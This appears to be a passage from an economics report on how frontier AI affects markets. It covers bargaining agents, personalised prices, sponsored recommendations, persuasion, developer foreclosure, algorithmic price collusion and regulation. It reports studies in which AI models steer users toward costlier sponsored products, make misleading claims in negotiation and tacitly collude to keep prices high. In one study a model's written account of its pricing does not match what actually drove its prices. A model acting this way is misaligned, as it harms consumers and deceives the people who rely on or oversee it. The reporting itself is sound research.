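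*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) simulated larger purchases, including cars and houses. It compared deals between two strong agents with deals in which one side had a weaker model. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more, while weak sellers accepted 7 to 14 percent less. Some weak agents also failed to follow their instructions. The smaller of two Qwen models in the main comparison exceeded its buyer's budget in almost 12 percent of cases. All the models tested are now well behind the frontier.

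Later work complicates the idea that the more capable agent wins. Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). The paper simulated 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a buyer with private information about demand. Greater capability helped agents a great deal in avoiding blunders. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations, and the strongest tier never did.

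But when the models came from different companies, capability was a poor predictor of which one got the larger share. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27 percent of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models. Among OpenAI's models, the better one did get slightly better terms. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its result may not hold for models from different companies.

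Liang and Xu also found that the agents took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and that this delay destroyed 21 to 34 percent of the possible gains. That figure depends on how much the researchers assumed delay shrinks the gains, and agents that exchange offers in seconds may lose much less.

### Knowing the buyer's limit and using it

In the $100 example, the seller's AI has to infer the buyer's limit and then exploit it. Models seem to be much better at inferring the limit than at exploiting it.

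*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent shopped for headphones on behalf of invented consumers, such as a consultant who travels a lot. Each consumer's description suggested a spending limit between $50 and $500 without stating it. Another model then read the agent's conversation with a seller's agent and estimated the limit. On average, its estimates rose by $100 for every $100 increase in the intended limit, and the typical error was $48. When the agent was instead given an exact budget and told to keep it secret, the estimates rose by only $21 for every $100 increase in the budget.

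A shopper therefore reveals more by describing their life to an agent than by giving it a secret price limit. Removing every personal detail from the conversations made almost no difference, because the agent's questions and hesitations revealed the limit. But the experiment involved no real shoppers, and recovering the price range that a written description suggests is probably easier than working out what an actual person would pay.

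Exploiting the other side's limit is harder. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain over cheap groceries such as rice and soap, sometimes telling one side both limits. With all five models tested, the uninformed side got between 58 and 70 percent of the gains, although theory predicts that the informed side will take most of them. Uninformed agents opened with extreme offers, often beyond what the other side could accept, while informed agents made milder opening offers and conceded more. The informed agents also made misleading claims, but gained nothing from them.

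*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in simulated car sales with ten terms to settle. Sellers that knew the buyer's priorities ended up worse off than sellers that did not. The better-informed sellers' written reasoning showed that they understood what the buyer wanted, and they mostly agreed to it.

Training can change how a model bargains. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to maximise its profit, it struck better deals and became less honest. Buyers and sellers trained together bargained aggressively, which favoured sellers and left the two sides with less in total than untrained agents. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained seller faced three buyers whose opening bids were similarly low. It talked to all three, found that only one kept raising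 its offer, and sold to that buyer, who had the highest budget.

The poor bargaining of ordinary models is weak evidence that consumers are safe, because it may only reflect training that rewards being agreeable. A frontier developer could train a much stronger bargaining model for profit, but a large retailer could do the same with an open-weight model, so the danger does not depend entirely on who leads in AI.

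### Personalised prices

Shops rarely haggle, but a seller that can infer the most each customer would pay can quote each one a different price. This can reduce waste. The monopolist in the earlier example, whose unit cost was $2, sold only to the ten customers who would pay $10 and not to the ten who would pay $5. If it could charge each customer their limit, it would sell to all twenty and recover the $30 of lost gains, but it would keep the full $30.

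If only five of the twenty customers would pay $10, the best single price is $5, and everyone buys. Personalised prices would then create no new gains and would cost those five customers an extra $25 in total.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a pricing experiment at a recruitment website to estimate that personalised prices would raise profits by 19 percent over the best single price. Customers as a group would lose, but more than 60 percent of them would be better off.

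Regulators have established that firms have the tools to tailor prices to individual shoppers, but not how much shoppers lose as a result. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published initial findings on companies that sell pricing tools. These companies had at least 250 clients, and their tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The agency did not estimate how much prices changed. A 2018 study for the European Commission found price differences in only 6 percent of comparisons of identical products online, with a median difference of less than 2 percent. An AI assistant can learn much more about a shopper than the websites in that study could, so those figures may not predict future price differences well.

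### Assistants with a stake in the choice

An assistant that recommends products has a conflict of interest if its owner earns more from one choice than from another. Suppose a shopper would gain $30 from product A and $22 from product B, and the maker of B pays the assistant's owner $5 per sale. If the assistant recommends B and the shopper buys it, the $5 is a transfer between companies. The shopper loses $8, which is waste unless B's maker earns at least $8 more from the sale than A's maker would have.

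The owner also has a reason for restraint, because users can leave or pay for a version without advertisements. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that earns money from advertising and subscriptions. A more capable assistant makes advertising more valuable because it can match products to users better, but users also lose more when advertising interferes with it.

Companies already face this conflict. ChatGPT shows advertisements on its free and low-cost plans, as Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) describe in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in September 2026. Someone who clicks an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. A sponsored recommendation within an ordinary answer would be much harder to recognise, because the user would not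 have clicked an advertisement first.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how well sponsored recommendations work in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
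| --- | --- | --- |
| Placed high in search results | 22% | 3% |
| Shown first by a neutral chatbot | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. The labels helped readers identify sponsored books but had no statistically significant effect on what they chose.

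But the readers do not seem to have ended up with worse books. About a third kept their book when offered a dollar instead, and this share did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good as the others on average. In a real market, the firms most willing to pay for promotion might be those whose products sell badly without it.

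*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where following the sponsor's interest would clearly hurt the user. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83 percent of the time even though it cost almost twice as much, and most models put the company's interests first in several kinds of conflict. Users may have a simple defence. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a prompt of about thirty tokens asking for a table removed the steering in all twelve models tested, although harmful sponsored products remained a problem. But people have to know about it, and most readers in the book experiment never suspected that the chatbot was steering them.

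These experiments measure what models can do when someone gives them products to promote. They are not evidence that any company secretly does this in its own assistant. An outsider would struggle to find out whether one does, because a company can change an assistant's hidden instructions at any time.

### Persuasion

An AI that persuades well could discover that the buyer's limit is $100 and then raise it to $110. There is strong evidence that AI can be this persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations in which AI or human persuaders tried to change people's views or get them to donate. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who prepared in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions on British policy issues by 8.3 points on a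 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more.

Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money than professional canvassers in a test with a £1 bonus that people could keep or give to Save the Children. It increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart. Five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again. This limits its use in politics but matters less in sales, where the effect only needs to last until the customer pays.

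All of these people had agreed to talk about the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not. They built an everyday chatbot and gave it to 3,160 people. For eight weeks, it argued against some users' existing views of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

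The covert version failed largely because it had few chances to work. Even after the researchers added prompts that encouraged people to talk about economics, 40 percent of the group never saw the subject mentioned. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

Their result is less reassuring about shopping. Someone who asks an assistant which book or car to buy has already raised the subject, so the assistant does not have to wait for a chance to persuade them. That probably explains much of why hidden persuasion worked on readers choosing e-books but barely changed political views. The two experiments also differ in how much people care about the choice. It is easier to switch someone from one unfamiliar novel to another than to change their mind about a policy.

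### How AI could help the weaker side

In most of the examples so far, the seller has the advantage. But large firms had skilled negotiators, lawyers and pricing analysts long before AI, while most consumers had none. Cheap AI advice could therefore help consumers more than firms.

Even a weak agent can be better than none. In the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 got buyers an average of 3 percent off the retail price when it faced a much stronger seller. Two strong agents settled at 6 percent off. A buyer who would otherwise have paid full price therefore gains from a weak agent, though less than from a strong one. But sellers might respond to widespread haggling by raising their list prices.

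AI also makes it easier for buyers to compare sellers. Suppose several sellers offer the $100 machine for $80, and getting another quote takes effort that the buyer values at $5. A seller can raise its price to $84 without losing a buyer who is already in the shop. If every seller does this, each can raise its price again, and prices can climb until they approach the buyer's limit, even with many sellers. If an AI agent can collect twenty quotes for a few cents, a buyer will leave to save a dollar, and competition pushes the price down towards the seller's cost of $60. The seller may still know that the buyer would pay $100, but it can't charge that much when a rival will sell for $62.

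Hadfield and Koh expect agents to intensify competition by lowering search costs and improving information about products. Shahidi and colleagues, in their chapter for the same conference, also expect lower costs of searching and making contracts, but they warn that sellers may obscure their prices and that agents may flood markets with enquiries.

The benefits could be greatest where the same expert diagnoses a problem and sells the solution. A mechanic can quote $900 for a repair when the car has a $150 fault if the customer cannot check. If a second opinion costs $100 in fees and time, many customers will not get one. An AI that reads the car's fault codes for a dollar makes checking worthwhile for everyone, and a mechanic who expects customers to check has less reason to lie. The same could apply to dentists, builders and financial advisers. But the AI needs evidence that the expert does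 not control, because if the mechanic supplies the only readings, the AI may repeat a wrong diagnosis.

Some workplace evidence suggests that AI helps less skilled workers most. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) cites several studies in which it raised the productivity of inexperienced staff, but expresses doubt that this pattern will last once agents carry out whole tasks independently. In bargaining, the benefit may come from delegation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes an experiment in which 243 people bargained in groups of three and could get help from an AI. The groups' total gains rose significantly only when the AI could act for them, yet 44 percent of participants preferred an AI that only gave advice and 19 percent preferred one that acted. People may therefore miss many of the benefits because they want to stay in control, which is understandable if they are unsure whose interests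 the agent serves.

### Who controls the agent, and who can buy it

An agent that finds the lowest price for a shopper could use the same skills to find the highest price the shopper will pay. It therefore matters most who instructs the agent and who profits from its choices. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points out that agents acting for users could weaken the power that online platforms now have over them. Assistants owned by the platforms and free assistants funded by commissions are unlikely to do this, so people who cannot afford a subscription may end up with less loyal agents.

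It also matters whether both sides can buy the same model. When developers sell their best models to everyone, a customer can use the same one as a bank or car dealer. In Project Deal, the better agent was worth roughly $2.50 per item, so paying for it would make sense only if it cost less than that per deal. The expense is much easier to justify for a house than for a small purchase. But if a developer keeps its strongest model for itself or a few selected firms, other customers can't buy an equally capable one at any price.

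Identical models do not guarantee an even split. When Liang and Xu gave both sides the same model, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The level of patience each agent was told to show explained most of the variation in the split. A firm that negotiates thousands of similar contracts can test which instructions work best, while someone buying a house may do it only once or twice in a lifetime. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that even if rival persuaders have equal access to the best AI, its developer can decide which positions it will argue for.

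Even an excellent AI agent gives little leverage to a buyer facing a single seller, or to a worker in a town with one employer, because they have no alternative to turn to. Writers and researchers who license their work to AI developers have a similar problem. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* proposes that they negotiate jointly, because a developer can usually do without any one of them but not without all of them at once.

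## Could frontier developers shut out rivals or keep prices high?

Many AI products run on a model that another company owns. A start-up that sells a coding assistant may pay Anthropic for every request its users make, while Anthropic sells its own coding assistant. Such a supplier can engage in foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or a route to customers, or offering it on worse terms. It could refuse or delay access, charge rivals more, keep the best features for its own product, or watch which products succeed on its model and copy them. Prices can also stay high without foreclosure if competing sellers avoid undercutting each other.

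### When cutting off a customer pays

Suppose a frontier developer earns a monthly profit of $6 in access fees for each user of an independent coding app and $15 for each user of its own app. If it cuts off the independent app, it loses $6 for every one of that app's users and gains $15 for each one who switches to its own app. Cutting off the independent app is profitable only if more than 40 percent of its users switch.

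The number of users who move depends on what other models the app could use. If another developer sells a model that is nearly as good, the app can switch to it, and perhaps one user in ten leaves for the first developer's product. The first developer then gives up $6 per user to gain $1.50. If no other model is nearly as good and seven in ten users leave, it gives up $6 to gain $10.50.

Offering a rival worse terms can have the same effect as refusing it access. If the developer sells its own app for $20 per user and charges a rival $17 per user for access, a rival with $5 per user in other costs loses $2 on each user if it matches the developer's price. Economists call this a margin squeeze.

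An old objection is that a monopoly supplier often earns more by selling to a good rival than by destroying it. If users would pay $30 for the independent app and only $20 for the developer's own, the developer can raise its access fee and take most of the extra $10. The objection is weaker if the developer charges everyone the same listed price, or if it fears that the app will later move its users to a competing model.

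Copying a successful customer is harder to judge, because users gain a second seller at first but get fewer new products later. If start-ups spend $1 million on each of ten ideas and only one succeeds, that one must earn $10 million to cover all ten. If they expect the developer to copy the winner and take half of its profits, they will try fewer ideas. Any competitor can imitate a popular product, but the developer can also see usage growing before the public does. When Anthropic added legal tools to Claude Cowork in February 2026, firms such as Harvey were already selling legal products built on other companies' models. However, the legal market is large enough to attract any developer, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic chose it by studying its customers' usage.

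### Disputes over access

Unequal access goes back at least to GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave certain companies, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, an advantage over their competitors by letting them use the model early. Developers have ordinary reasons to test a product with a few customers first, and the advantage shrank once other companies could use the model.

Restricted releases in 2026 made concerns about competition more serious. For nine weeks, the organisations in Project Glasswing could use a much better hacking model than anyone else could buy. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance. A small security company outside the project would have been at a disadvantage even if Anthropic had chosen the members purely for safety reasons.

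In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it had sold to Windsurf, a popular coding assistant. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that the company got less than five days' notice and warned of harm beyond Windsurf, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said, adding that Anthropic was also short of computing power.

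The takeover fell through a month later. Cognition, another coding company, bought Windsurf instead, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude once OpenAI was no longer the buyer. This timing fits Kaplan's main explanation better than the shortage of computing power. It also gives little support to the idea that Anthropic planned to eliminate an independent rival. But Windsurf's users still lost a model they wanted for a time because OpenAI had planned to buy the company.

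Two months after the Windsurf cut-off, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had found OpenAI engineers using its coding tool before the launch of GPT-5 and considered this a direct violation of its terms. According to The Decoder, those terms forbid customers from reverse-engineering the models or using them to develop competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating rivals' systems is standard in the industry and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

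There is a good case for some restriction of this kind, because distillation lets rivals copy an expensive model cheaply, which reduces the reward for building one. But a general-purpose model competes with many products, so a ban on "competing products" could cover much of what a customer might want to build, and it would broaden each time the developer entered a new market. The harm depends on how the developer enforces the ban. In the OpenAI case, the excluded firm had its own frontier model, so losing access could hardly drive it out of the market.

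### Owning the chips, the cloud and the product

Vertical integration means one company owns several stages of production. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models and puts them into Gmail and its office software. Amazon and Microsoft have designed their own chips, and Nvidia offers models along with its chips.

Integration can lower prices, because separate companies each add a markup. Suppose an AI product would sell 100 units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar added to its price, and its only cost is $20 per unit to run the model. If one company owns the model, another sells the product and neither has competitors, the developer maximises its profit by charging the seller $60 per unit, and the seller then maximises its own by charging customers $80. They sell 20 units and earn $1,200 between them. A company that owned both the model and the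 product would charge $60, sell 40 units and earn $1,600, so both the company and its customers would gain. Korinek and Vipra add that integration can improve quality control and protect firms that invest in specialised equipment from partners who later demand better terms.

The benefit is smaller where competition already keeps markups low. The risks are greatest where the integrated company controls something that rivals cannot easily replace. Korinek and Vipra gave the example of Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider while building competing models. They thought Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. Microsoft gave up the exclusivity in 2025, and OpenAI now also rents computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon. Data may also be hard to replace. Google, Meta and xAI have trained models on posts and videos from their groups'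 own platforms, and companies with a lot of data have restricted the crawlers other developers rely on.

Competition authorities have examined these partnerships closely but have mostly not intervened. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that deals between cloud companies and AI developers could limit other firms' access to computing power and raise the cost of switching, but they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The decision was about the authority's powers, so it did not clear the partnership of harming competition.

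Courts and regulators have acted more firmly on access to customers. In September 2025 an American judge banned exclusive deals to distribute Google's Gemini app and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, as remedies for its illegal monopoly in search. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp, and in February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that the exclusion broke EU law. Meta replied that the chatbots strained systems built for other purposes and that rivals had many other ways to reach users. These cases rest on the companies' power in search or messaging, which is much older than any lead in AI.

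### How many firms can hold a cartel together?

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and agree to charge the monopoly price. The monopoly profit in each period is M, so each firm gets M/n. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole market for one period and earns about M. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit after that.

Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. Staying in the cartel is worth

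M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (M/n)/(1 − δ),

and cheating is worth M. The cartel therefore holds if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With three firms, δ must be at least 0.67, and with ten it must be at least 0.90. Cheating triples a firm's profit for one period in a cartel of three but multiplies it by ten in a cartel of ten, so a larger cartel needs more patient members.

If the others take k periods to notice the cheating, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. When a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, three firms can sustain a cartel even if cheating stays hidden for almost four years, while ten firms must notice it within one year. Pricing software that checks competitors' public prices every hour would detect cheating almost immediately, and by this formula even hundreds of firms could collude. In practice, the firms would also have to settle on a price without talking and distinguish cheating from a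 change in demand, which are both harder with more firms.

Three or four frontier developers are few enough to satisfy the condition easily if they can see each other's prices. They publish list prices, but the discounts they negotiate privately with large customers can take rivals longer to discover.

Developers could also coordinate on quality. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce what paying subscribers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The suit relies largely on a September 12 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down together for safety, and on public replies from leaders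 of the other companies, who agreed with him the same day.

The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Amodei's essay had acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. Public statements of support are weaker evidence of an agreement than a private commitment to delay a particular model. But if the companies did make such a commitment for safety reasons, subscribers would still lose out, and a court would have to decide whether the motive excused the agreement.

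### Software that learns to keep prices high

The developers' customers could also end up charging high prices if they let software set them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which Q-learning algorithms, the same simple type as in the trading simulation, set the prices of similar products. The algorithms could not communicate, yet they learned to charge high prices and to punish a price cut with a temporary price war. With two sellers, they earned about 85 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would make compared with competing firms. The share fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

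The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. They could not observe adoption directly, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. One would expect this pattern from software that had learned to avoid competing, but they did not examine the software itself.

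Q-learning needs long, expensive training before it is useful, and competitors can exploit it. Language models avoid both problems. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the same kind of market. Each agent could see up to 100 rounds of past prices, plus its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

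All the agents charged more than competing firms would, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much. Agents that received a second reminder about profit earned close to monopoly profits. Agents whose instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more charged considerably less, although both groups stated this fact correctly when asked. Plans to avoid price wars were part of the cause of the high prices. When the researchers returned the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent raised its price by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much.

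Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the profit-focused wording. The agents charged an average price of 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price of 1.47 to the monopoly price of 1.92. They captured about 43 percent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would earn over competitive pricing.

The main rebuttal is that real sellers differ from one another. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were instructed to consider profits far into the future.

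| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on the market | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning algorithm | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

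Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so a capability gap between sellers may not protect buyers. Three sellers charged a larger premium over the competitive price than two did, perhaps partly because the competitive price falls when a third seller enters. With five sellers, most of the premium was gone.

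Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that mixing models from different companies protects buyers less than this suggests. Lee tested each combination of models in 20 runs of 200 rounds, with four sellers per market. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring, Gemini 72 percent and DeepSeek 24 percent. GPT captured none because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, which is worse for buyers. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly better for buyers than the average uniform market. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to push prices up, while Claude followed its rivals down. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking may not hold for frontier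 models.

Prices can also depend on how a seller connects a model to its market. In Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues' *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), two firms sold identical products and the cheaper one won every customer. Agents that saw the full history of their rival's prices and set a new price each round kept prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards competitive prices. Someone who inspected only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

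Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal collusion either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models. The most collusive one accurately reported that it meant to cooperate, but its account of how it chose its prices did not match what influenced them. The model with the most accurate account still charged more than competing firms would.

These experiments show that language models can keep prices high without instructions to collude. They do not measure how often this happens in real shops, which have many products, changing costs and customers who may leave without buying. Keppo and colleagues point out that sellers have used such agents too recently for large-scale public data to exist. Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, so better data may soon be available.

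### One model behind many sellers

Competing shops that rent the same model to set prices may behave alike, as traders who share a model may, and one update can change prices in thousands of places at once. The provider also has a commercial reason to avoid price wars, because sellers, not shoppers, pay for the software.

A rough calculation links this risk to concentration among providers. If sellers choose their providers independently, the chance that two randomly chosen sellers share a provider is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of the providers' market divided by 10,000. That chance is 25 percent with four equal providers, and 52 percent if one provider has 70 percent of the market and three others have 10 percent each. Lee's results suggest that the choice of model matters more than whether sellers share it. If so, concentration would increase the effects of one company's design choices,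 whether good or bad.

The nearest legal precedent is the Justice Department's case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that the software used competing landlords' confidential data, limited rent reductions and aligned their prices. RealPage also hosted meetings where landlords shared sensitive information. Prosecutors said one landlord told RealPage it had raised rents by more than 25 percent within 11 months of adopting the software, ProPublica reports. RealPage's lawyer said its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

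The complaint also alleged that RealPage had shut out rivals, because its agreements with landlords gave it so much confidential data that other software companies could not compete unless they made similar agreements (Justice Department, 2025). Pooled customer data can therefore both help sellers coordinate and protect their supplier from competition.

RealPage agreed in November 2025 to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and to train its models on confidential data only when that data is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and to accept a monitor for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the deal included no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'*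 (2025) called the deal a green light for algorithmic price-fixing.

Renters did get money from a separate case against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies denied wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement site (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

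The precedent covers only part of what language models might do. The government's case relied on confidential data passing through a common supplier and on meetings between competitors. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, the agents had access only to prices any shopper could see, and the sellers had no contact. A pricing agent that worked this way would comply with the RealPage restrictions on confidential data and could still keep prices high.

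### Falling prices, new leaders and the cost of switching

Model developers currently seem to be competing rather than acting as a cartel. Quality-adjusted prices have fallen steeply since 2024, and Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent within 20 months of GPT-4's release.

Falling prices alone do not rule out market power, because costs may be falling faster. If the cost of an answer drops from $10 to $1 while the price drops from $12 to $3, customers pay 75 percent less but the markup rises from 20 to 200 percent of cost. To rule out market power, an authority would need the developers' current costs, which are largely private. The OECD adds that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so a customer's total bill can rise as the price per token falls. A larger bill for more work leaves customers more exposed to a later price rise,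 but it is not a sign of market power.

Frequent changes of leader make a cartel of developers harder to sustain. In a cartel of three developers, for example, a secret discount might take three months to discover. If each developer has a 40 percent chance of falling too far behind in that time to benefit from the cartel, a dollar of next quarter's cartel profit is worth only 60 cents to it today, even ignoring interest. That is less than the 67 cents needed to sustain the cartel. If the chance of falling behind were 10 percent, the dollar would be worth 90 cents and the cartel could hold. Competition authorities should therefore worry more about a period of stable leadership than about a single high price.

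Switching is technically easy for many customers, since a programmer can often replace one model with another by changing a few lines of code. That protects companies like Windsurf as long as other good models are on sale. But most companies send nearly all their requests to one model, and the OECD expects security concerns to make switching harder as agents become part of companies' internal systems. Customers may then have to buy a model and its security software together, which would favour large integrated suppliers.

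Competition between developers protects people who buy AI, but not people who buy petrol, groceries or flights from sellers that use AI to set prices. When developers compete by cutting prices, smaller shops can afford pricing agents, so software that avoids price wars could spread to more markets.

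## Why might existing regulation work less well?

Regulators have long known less than the firms they oversee. Telephone companies and railways understood their own costs better than the officials who set their prices, and economists have modelled how that ignorance harms the public. Frontier AI worsens this problem only if it makes inspections less informative, slower or easier for the firm to influence.

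### The price of not knowing

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) works out the best a regulator can do when only the firm knows its costs. Suppose a service is worth 20 to the public and only one firm can supply it. The firm's cost is equally likely to be 4 or 10, and only the firm knows which. The regulator makes a single offer, and the firm accepts if the offer covers its cost. The regulator cares only about the service's value to the public minus the payment.

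An offer of 10 always secures the service and leaves the public with 10. An offer of 4 would leave the public with 16, but only a low-cost firm would accept it. The firm has a low cost half the time, so the public's average gain would be 8. The regulator therefore does best to offer 10. A low-cost firm keeps 6 more than its cost, which economists call an information rent, and this rent averages 3. The rent is a transfer, because the public still gets the service every time.

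Now suppose the cost is 1 or 13. The average is still 7, but the regulator is more uncertain. An offer of 13 leaves the public with 7. An offer of 1 leaves it with 19 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 9.5. So the regulator does best to offer 1. Half the time, it then loses a service that a high-cost firm could have supplied for 7 less than it is worth. Greater uncertainty therefore produces an average loss of 3.5 that nobody receives, instead of the transfer in the previous case.

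An audit helps in both cases. Suppose it reveals the cost with probability q, and the regulator then pays exactly that cost. Otherwise, the regulator makes the same offer as before. The expected rent in the first case falls from 3 to 3(1 − q), and the expected waste in the second falls from 3.5 to 3.5(1 − q).

Good accounts solve only part of the problem. In *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993), Laffont and Tirole consider a regulator that can see what the firm spent but not how hard it tried to save money. The regulator's best option is to offer a choice of contracts, some close to a fixed price and others that repay most of the firm's costs. An efficient firm picks a contract close to a fixed price and still keeps a rent, which is profit beyond what it would need to accept the contract.

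A frontier developer might know the cost of a precaution when its regulator does not, and the information rent it gains might be leniency. If the developer claims that two more months of testing would ruin a product, an official who cannot check the claim must either accept less testing or risk blocking something useful.

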